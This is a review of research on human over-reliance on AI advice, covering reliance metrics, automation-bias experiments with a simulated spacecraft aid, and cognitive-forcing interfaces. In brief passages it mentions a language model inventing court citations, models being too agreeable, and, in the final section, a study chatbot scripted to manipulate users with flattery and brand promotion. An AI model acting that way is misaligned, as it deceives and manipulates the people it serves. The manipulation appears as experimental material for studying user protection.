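# Training people to handle faulty AI: explanations, cognitive biases and over-reliance

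## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is the acceptance of AI advice that is wrong. The term applies when an AI system recommends something and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, a loan officer looks at a risk score, or a programmer considers a block of AI-written code. People are kept in the process partly to catch the system's mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act calls for such oversight in high-stakes uses. But people often miss the mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented.

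The problem is older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied automation, called excessive dependence on a machine "misuse" and the neglect of a useful one "disuse". For AI systems, a popular remedy has been to show explanations, meaning reasons given with the advice, whether or not they reflect how the system produced it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) lists experiments in which explanations helped people use advice well and others in which people with explanations accepted more bad advice. Other researchers have tried teaching people through practice with systems that fail, lessons on where a system errs, and interfaces that prompt them to check. Whether teaching works depends a good deal on whether researchers count both accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, because a person can reduce one by doing more of the other.

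### Four outcomes

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) infers reliance from behaviour, so a person who follows advice is relying on it. Trust is an attitude, and people can rely on advice without trusting its source. For example, a client may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available.

Advice is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

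| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance therefore means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice case by case, not accepting some correct overall proportion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven. Someone who accepts every recommendation gets seven decisions right, and someone who rejects every one gets three. Someone who accepts exactly seven could get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven they accept. So the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of judgement. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure, since it can rise merely because people defer more often to a system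 that is usually right.

### Two ratios

Suppose a person and an AI reach the same answer. Did the person rely on the AI, or would they have answered that way anyway? Nobody can tell from the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues get round this by having people answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after, and by counting only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. They then compute two ratios:

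- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the person is right on 60 at first and the AI is right on 75.

| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | What the person does next |
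|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps 9, switches 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches 12, keeps 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the wrong answer |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is 9 out of 15, or 60%. The person over-relied 6 times, under-relied 18 times and finished with 66 right answers (45 + 9 + 12). Accepting all of the AI's advice would have produced 75 right answers, with ratios of 100% and 0%. The two ratios are used together because someone can score well without judging the advice at all.

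Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. All of them saw the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In that experiment, explanations seem to have helped people take good advice without making them detectably worse at rejecting bad advice.

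Both low figures are for taking correct advice, and this pattern is common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. When people's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they took the advice in 34% of cases. They kept a correct first answer against wrong advice in 80% of cases. Because the AI was usually right, rejecting correct advice caused more errors than abandoning a correct answer. On these estimates, people got about 14 decisions in every 100 wrong by rejecting correct advice and fewer than 3 by abandoning a correct answer.

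Studies that ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice may understate over-reliance. Someone who has just committed to an answer may cling to it, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn, and in much real work the advice is on the screen from the start. But showing the advice at once can inflate over-reliance, because paid online participants then have little reason to engage with the question, as Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) argue in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Results from the two designs are hard to compare directly.

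### Discrimination and caution

Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 50 of them. The invented figures below show the person's decisions at first, after a stern warning that AI makes mistakes, and after a lesson that actually helps the person spot the mistakes.

| | At the outset | After the warning | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
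| Wrong advice accepted, of 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The warning cuts over-reliance from 30 cases to 10 but raises under-reliance from 10 to 30, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report a success, even though the person has become more cautious without learning which advice is wrong. Only the lesson improves discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

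Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of right advice a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

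A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a person is generally ready to accept advice, and a positive c means they are generally reluctant. In the example, d′ is 0.59 both before and after the warning, while c goes from −0.55 to +0.55. After the lesson, d′ is 1.68 and c is zero.

How readily people accept advice still affects their results. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI judged 87% of hotel reviews correctly, while unaided people judged 51% correctly, barely better than chance. Accepting more of the AI's advice would have made them much more accurate. That policy is sensible when the adviser is much more accurate than the person, but it doesn't make the person better at catching the adviser's errors.

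Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, report a real case of accuracy rising in this way. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), which is close to what would happen if people had just agreed with the AI more often. The difference for wrong advice is less certain because there was less wrong advice, but nothing in the data suggests that the second group was better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants took agreement between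 the two partial verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether it was right.

Bo and colleagues found the opposite shift. Their 400 participants answered law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from a language model. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that left the answer implicit. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but in most cases they also reduced useful reliance. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports a similar shift in an image-classification experiment with 126 people, where explanations with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance.

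### Inconsistent measurement

Researchers disagree on which of these quantities to report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and kept 22 of 729 search results. They found three competing views. Ten studies compare the final decision with the advice, regardless of what the person thought beforehand. Ten use the before-and-after logic of Schemmer and colleagues. Two examine whether the technology dominates the person, for better or worse.

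These views classify the same event differently. When the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person stays wrong, studies of final decisions count the case as over-reliance, before-and-after studies exclude it, and dominance studies call it "detrimental reliance". Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is appropriate reliance under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

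The choice changes the numbers a lot. In the first invented example above, the AI gave wrong advice 25 times and the person ended up wrong in 16 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 64%. Counting only the 15 cases where the person had started out right gives 6 out of 15, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their text as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in their appendix divides switches from right to wrong by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 out of 45, or 13%. All three rates come from the same person's decisions, so comparing over-reliance rates from different experiments means little until one has checked the denominators.

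Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, so some of those thirteen could not have detected whether an intervention merely made people more cautious. Twenty used lay people or online crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI, whose advice the experimenters scripted to control when it was wrong. Scripting makes comparisons clean but somewhat artificial, and Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, complain that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that measures based on outcomes cannot distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance, and changing the denominator does not solve this. A person who checks the advice carefully and is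 still mistaken gets the same score as one who clicks "accept" without reading it.

### Four misconceptions

A wrong belief is a natural target for training, and people bring several kinds to AI advice.

Everyone who uses an AI system has a mental model of it, a working picture of what it can do and where it fails. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) links poor mental models to misplaced trust. Bo and colleagues mention people who assume that language models must be skilled at mathematics because they are computer programs, which is a bad inference even if a particular model is good at mathematics.

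People also misjudge their own skill. Overrating it leads them to reject good advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues note as a cause of under-reliance. People who underrate their skill may give up a correct answer when the AI disagrees.

People can also have misconceptions about the task. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is. For example, an AI might flag 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flag 10% of those who do not. If 10 in 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 9 of the ill patients and 99 healthy ones. A flagged patient then has about an 8% chance of being ill, but a doctor who forgets how rare the disease is will think the patient is almost certainly ill.

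A last group concerns what people take an explanation to prove. According to research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Schemmer and colleagues add that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, in which case its content hardly affects whether they are persuaded.

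### Biases and attention

Someone can hold none of these beliefs and still over-rely. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for information, as when a pharmacist who used to look up drug interactions now waits for the software to flag them. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, such as dispensing a dangerous combination that the software didn't flag. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as giving the dose the software recommends when the correct dose is on the chart in front of the pharmacist. Complacency is checking a system less than its reliability warrants, as when the pharmacist stops looking at the alerts log after a good month.

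Other biases affect human judgement in general, with or without machines. Anchoring pulls later judgements towards a starting value. For example, a car appraiser who first sees an AI estimate of €12,000 will tend to give a figure closer to it than one who inspects the car first. Confirmation bias is the preference for evidence that fits what one already thinks. A manager who suspects an employee of leaking documents may accept a chatbot's agreement as proof. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models are often too agreeable.

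Psychologists also distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, such as accepting a summary because it reads well, from slow, deliberate thinking, such as comparing the summary line by line with the original document. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* used brain recordings to gauge mental workload in a laboratory study of 34 people. Participants relied appropriately on the AI when workload was low and tended to over-rely on it when workload was high. Explanations made no significant difference. The sample is small, and people also have the least knowledge for checking advice on hard questions, so effort may not be the only cause of over-reliance. Researchers also disagree about whether skipping the check is a bias or a choice about where effort is worthwhile. The maze experiments described below address this dispute.

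The older literature was pessimistic about whether training can help. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the evidence on automated and decision-support systems and found complacency where other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. However, practice with a system that fails in front of the learner differs from practice with one that works.

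## Practising with a system that fails: the Berlin process-control experiments

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested that difference in a series of experiments published from 2006 onwards. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail, and let some see it fail during practice. Then they made the aid fail in the main session and recorded who noticed.

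### The task and the aid

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep variables such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within target ranges until something fails, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator then has to work out what went wrong and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds. Meanwhile, the operator also has to record a reading every minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appears.

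The aid raises an alarm when a fault occurs and displays a diagnosis with recommended actions. The experimenters scripted the alarms and diagnoses, so they could test for omission errors by keeping the aid silent during a fault and for commission errors by having it display a wrong diagnosis.

Checking leaves a trace in this simulation. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that an operator needs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, which gives the researchers two measures:

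- Checking behind the alarm is the number of clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid shows nothing wrong. Someone who leaves detection to the alarm has little reason to look at the readings then.
- Checking of diagnoses is the share of relevant readings that the operator opens before ordering a repair. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings bear on each diagnosis. An operator who opens three out of four scores 0.75.

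Low scores indicate complacency more directly than a questionnaire about trust could, although a click proves only that a reading was on the screen.

### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one for not following the instructions. On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they practised with a diagnostic aid after being explicitly warned that it might fail and told to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but gave no response to two of the ten for the other half. The experimenter gave feedback after each practice unit so nobody could overlook the failures.

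The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth, and dealt correctly with the rest.

At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to respond before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. These percentages fit 8 out of 10 and 2 out of 11, which leaves two of the 23 students unaccounted for, and the paper doesn't explain why. If both were in the warning-only group and noticed the fault, that group's failure rate would still be 67%, far above the other group's.

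The comparison favours practice with failures slightly more than it appears to, because the informed students were told that the aid could fail but then watched it succeed all ten times, so their own practice contradicted the warning.

The groups hardly differed at the second missed alarm, when 22.2% of the informed students and 18.2% of the experienced ones failed to respond. By then the informed students had also experienced one missed alarm, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from two in practice. In a real control room, that first missed alarm might lead to an accident.

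The experienced students also checked the readings more often while no alarm was showing, at 19.1 clicks per minute against 14.4 over the first nine faults. The difference is only just statistically significant. But the students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked measurably more beforehand than those who didn't catch it. The sample may have been too small to reveal a link, or the experienced students may have looked at the right readings at the right time, which a count of clicks would not show.

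### From alarms to diagnoses

Experiencing missed alarms had no detectable effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and they were split almost evenly between the groups.

Students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked more thoroughly earlier in the session, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Practice with missed alarms had not taught anyone to check this thoroughly.

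The even split at the fourteenth fault is weaker evidence than it appears, because both groups had by then experienced two missed alarms during the test itself. Checking during the first nine faults gives a cleaner comparison. Strikingly, though, most students still accepted the aid's advice on the fourteenth fault, even though it had failed on the one immediately before.

In an earlier experiment, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) used the same kind of task but included false diagnoses in the practice phase. Students who had seen these checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the alarm was silent. So each kind of failure changed only how students checked the function that had failed.

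Both halves of this pattern depend on finding no difference in a small group, so the experiments could have missed a modest spillover from one function to the other. The finding about silent periods in the 2006 experiment also came from an exploratory analysis. Still, mirror-image results from two experiments are harder to attribute to chance than either result alone. They contradict Muir and Moray's (1996) finding that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

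Bahner and colleagues consider the narrowness a good sign, because operators should distinguish the unreliable parts of a system from the reliable ones. But the students made this distinction only coarsely, since they learned which function to doubt and still had to check the readings to find out which diagnosis was wrong. The narrowness also makes training more laborious, because a course has to include failures of every function that matters. This is easy enough for an aid with two functions, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways than a practice session can include. That is one reason to try describing failures in words, as the onboarding experiments do.

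### How long the effect lasts

A larger experiment, with 88 engineering students, varied how long the aid worked properly before it failed. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the experiment, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account. Because both papers describe the same students, they count as one piece of evidence. All the students had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. In this version, the aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis.

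For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then diagnosed either 5 faults correctly over half an hour, or 20 over two hours, before giving a false diagnosis at the end. The researchers told everyone to expect a longer session so that nobody could anticipate the end. The table shows how many students followed the final false diagnosis.

| False diagnosis at the start | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
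|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who experienced a single early failure made far fewer commission errors overall. The difference is statistically significant, but one more error in that group would have made it non-significant at the usual 5% level. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the count was three errors against two, which is no evidence that the protection lasted for two hours, but the numbers are too low to be good evidence that it faded.

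In the groups without an early failure, fewer students erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a long run of good advice would make people careless.

The click data are more encouraging about how long the effect lasts. In the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced an early system failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not detectably narrow during the session, and the additional checking took no measurable extra time.

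Trust, rated on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the early failure and then climbed back. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one false diagnosis. Checking stayed at its high level while trust recovered, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was fading.

Two hours is a short time to train operators. In both this experiment and the one on missed alarms, participants experienced the practice failures and took the test on the same day. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months and years in real work, and that laboratory experiments have to compress them into an afternoon.

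### Looking without seeing

Some students followed bad advice even though they had checked it. In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it.

Manzey and colleagues found the same thing in a separate experiment with 56 students, none of whom had met a failure during practice. Three groups of 14 each had an aid that took over a different amount of the job, and a fourth group had no aid. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its first false diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. Eleven of the 18 who went wrong had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was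 right.

The researchers stopped each of the 88 students' simulations as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, just four had comparable gaps in memory.

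Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and attribute it to people withdrawing their attention while continuing to check by routine. But the questions came after the decision, so a student who had already accepted the diagnosis may have remembered the flow as normal because the diagnosis implied it. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right. Either way, more clicks do not guarantee better judgement, and training that rewards people for opening the right readings could teach them to do so without using the readings to judge the diagnosis.

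### Can training prevent automation bias?

Manzey also co-wrote the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". His group's experiments support the claim about instructions. Every student received an explicit warning, but many still missed silent faults or followed false diagnoses, so the warning was not enough. The experiments can't show whether it helped a little, because no group went without it.

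The claim that automation bias cannot be prevented by training is too strong, unless "prevented" means "abolished". Practice with missed alarms cut omission errors, and an early false diagnosis cut later commission errors. Neither kind of error disappeared, and practice with failures of one function did little to reduce errors with the other. It would be fairer to say that training can reduce automation bias when it includes the kind of failure that people later meet. Manzey and colleagues themselves concluded in 2012 that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

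The size of the reduction in other settings is unknown. The share of students who followed a first false diagnosis was 74% in one experiment, 43% in another and about 20% in a third, although the tasks were nearly identical. These differences are larger than the effect of an early failure in the largest experiment, so only comparisons within an experiment are good evidence. The participants were engineering students, mostly men in their twenties, with a few hours' practice. They may resemble future control-room operators, but the findings are less applicable to other groups, such as trained physicians.

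It is also unclear whether the students became better judges of the aid or just warier of it. Each student met only one false diagnosis in the main test, or two with an early failure, which is too few to estimate how well any one of them could tell correct diagnoses from false ones. The papers do not report whether students who had seen the aid fail rejected more of its correct diagnoses, or raised more alarms when nothing was wrong. The 56-student experiment offers some indirect reassurance. Students with an aid got almost 100% of diagnoses right whenever the aid was right, and they hardly ever rejected good advice, although they had heard the warning and checked a good deal. However, they had not yet seen the aid fail.

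The task itself probably helped, because a student who doubted a diagnosis could usually check it by opening two to four readings, which clearly contradicted a false diagnosis. Students could therefore check the diagnoses they doubted instead of rejecting them all. They still checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. In the 56-student experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Much AI advice is far harder to verify, and a person who has learned to doubt it but has no practical way to check it can only guess when to reject it.

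## Making people think before accepting advice: the meal-planning experiment

Cognitive forcing adds a step to the interface that makes people think before they can accept advice. It works at the moment of decision, whereas the Berlin students practised with a faulty aid before they had to depend on it. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice, citing clinical research in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

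Buçinca and colleagues build on the distinction between intuitive and deliberate thinking. They argue that people avoid the effort of evaluating an AI's explanation for every decision, and instead follow its advice based on a general impression of its competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. Designers who add explanations usually assume that users will weigh each one and reject the advice when the reasoning looks wrong. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, better explanations alone will not help much, because the difficulty is getting people to think about them.

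### The task and the forcing designs

The participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

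The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had always overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Given a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and estimated the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for four possible substitutes. Someone who compared the list with the photograph could notice that the rice was missing.

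The researchers tried three forms of forcing:

- Advice on request: the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Deciding first: the participant gave an answer, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- A 30-second wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.

They compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation at once, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In another condition, people had no AI. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design and three wrong suggestions in each block.

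The analysis covers 199 of the 260 people recruited. The researchers excluded 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report, and 49 who had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. The ingredient check is a reasonable test of attention, but a careless participant who accepted every suggestion would have passed it, since the AI always named something on the plate. The check may therefore have kept more careless people in the ordinary designs than in the others, which would exaggerate the benefit of forcing. Since everyone saw two designs, the distortion is probably modest.

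### Fewer errors on wrong advice, but no overall gain

The table shows how often people found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The bottom row is estimated from the two rows above it, given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

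When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations almost never found the right ingredient, although about half of those without AI did. Compared with ordinary explanations, forcing more than tripled the success rate and reduced over-reliance, which the researchers counted as choosing the AI's wrong ingredient, from 64% to 48%. Other mistakes stayed at about a quarter of answers. People with forcing still did much worse on these questions than people without AI.

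Across all questions, forcing and ordinary explanations did not differ significantly. Forcing produced a gain of 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but that was only a quarter of the questions, so it adds only about five points to the total. People with forcing also seem to have done about five points worse on the three-quarters of questions where the AI was right, which lowers the total by about four points. This estimate is too rough to establish that there was a loss, and the paper does not test for one separately. Even so, these results do not show that forcing would improve decisions overall, at least with an AI that is right three times out of four and much better than its users.

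Forcing seems to have made people at least somewhat selective about when to follow the AI, rather than just making them ignore it more often. Suppose they had ignored it on some questions, regardless of whether it was right, and answered those as well as people without AI. To raise their success on wrong advice from 8% to 27%, they would have had to ignore the AI on about 46% of questions. Their success across all questions would then have dropped to about 50%, but it was actually 57%. In the invented example at the start, a general warning could not have made people selective in this way.

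The result is weaker for the complete answer, which also required the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, 9% of complete answers were right with forcing and 3% with ordinary explanations. That difference is significant, but the drop in over-reliance from 30% to 26% is not. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that a wait works better than a button. The stakes were also low, since the task took about 15 minutes and only the best performer in each batch of participants earned a $3 bonus. People might make more effort without prompting if more depended on the answer, as the rival account based on effort and reward predicts.

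### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, give this claim only limited support.

| Rating | Ordinary explanations | Forcing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
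| Found the task difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

People found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not find the task harder, and they preferred either kind of AI help to working alone. The designs within each group did not differ significantly on any rating.

The argument for a trade-off rests mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it, did worse when its advice was wrong. This could happen even if the interface had no effect on satisfaction, because trusting people tend to follow advice, including wrong advice, whether it appears immediately or after 30 seconds. The correlation may therefore reflect differences between people more than the drawbacks of a particular design.

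Later papers still routinely cite the trade-off. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective designs frustrating, although the questionnaire did not ask about frustration. The meal-planning experiment is not strong evidence that forcing annoys people, though it may well annoy those who have to go through it many times a day.

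### Who benefited

Need for Cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and divided participants at the median. They worried that forcing might mainly help people already inclined to think hard, and concluded that it did. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | Higher trait: ordinary explanations | Higher trait: forcing | Lower trait: ordinary explanations | Lower trait: forcing |
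|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Complete answer right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The benefit looks uneven mainly for complete answers, where only the half with the higher trait improved significantly. Over-reliance also fell significantly only in that half. But the researchers tested the effect of forcing in each half separately, and a significant result in only one half does not prove that the halves differ. It is reasonable to suspect that the benefit was unequal, but these tests do not establish it.

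With ordinary explanations, people who enjoyed thinking accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Enjoying thinking did not protect them on its own. The others found the right ingredient about as rarely, but more often picked a different wrong one.

Only the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking disliked forcing. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant changes, while the other half's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking might accept, and need, stricter forcing.

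Later findings on the trait are mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in the trait. This casts doubt on the trait's general importance, but the study compared styles of explanation and did not use forcing, so it does not show whether forcing helps people high in the trait more than others.

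### Withholding part of the explanation

A more recent form of forcing leaves a gap in the explanation for the person to fill. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

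Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This result fits poorly with the theory behind the meal-planning experiment. If people took explanations merely as a sign of competence, full explanations should not have helped, and the missing information in partial ones should have made people think. More likely, the full explanations made these suggestions easier to check, which is the mechanism *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes. People high in Need for Cognition gained more from the explanations in these experiments, as the 2021 results would suggest.

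### Forcing with language models

Language models often produce long drafts, which contain much more to check than a single recommendation. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review a model's plan for a writing job together with the finished draft. The jobs included analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

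One group had to say what the model had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. It did significantly better than the what-if question, but no forcing design differed significantly from the control condition, a "Proceed" button. The control group was hard to outperform because its members also had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well. Still, the results don't show that forcing works better than no forcing.

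The paper's regression analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the results more uncertain because it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the unadjusted scores. It puts the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback at less than half the control group's. It also finds that people were more accurate on plans with errors, whereas the unadjusted scores were lower on those plans. Both reversals would make sense if the regression had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, but nothing in the paper indicates this, and the paper describes the two rankings as consistent. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence for or against forcing.

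Participants' ratings also complicate the supposed trade-off. People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered only one, and more demanding than people who answered only the question about assumptions. So the longest procedure was the most popular, although it did not make people detectably better at catching errors. Whether people find a forcing step helpful or unhelpful is a bad guide to whether it works.

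### When a plain warning did more

When a chatbot mixes bad advice with helpful replies, people may not know which replies to scrutinize. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate program that monitors a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or promoting a particular brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at predetermined points.

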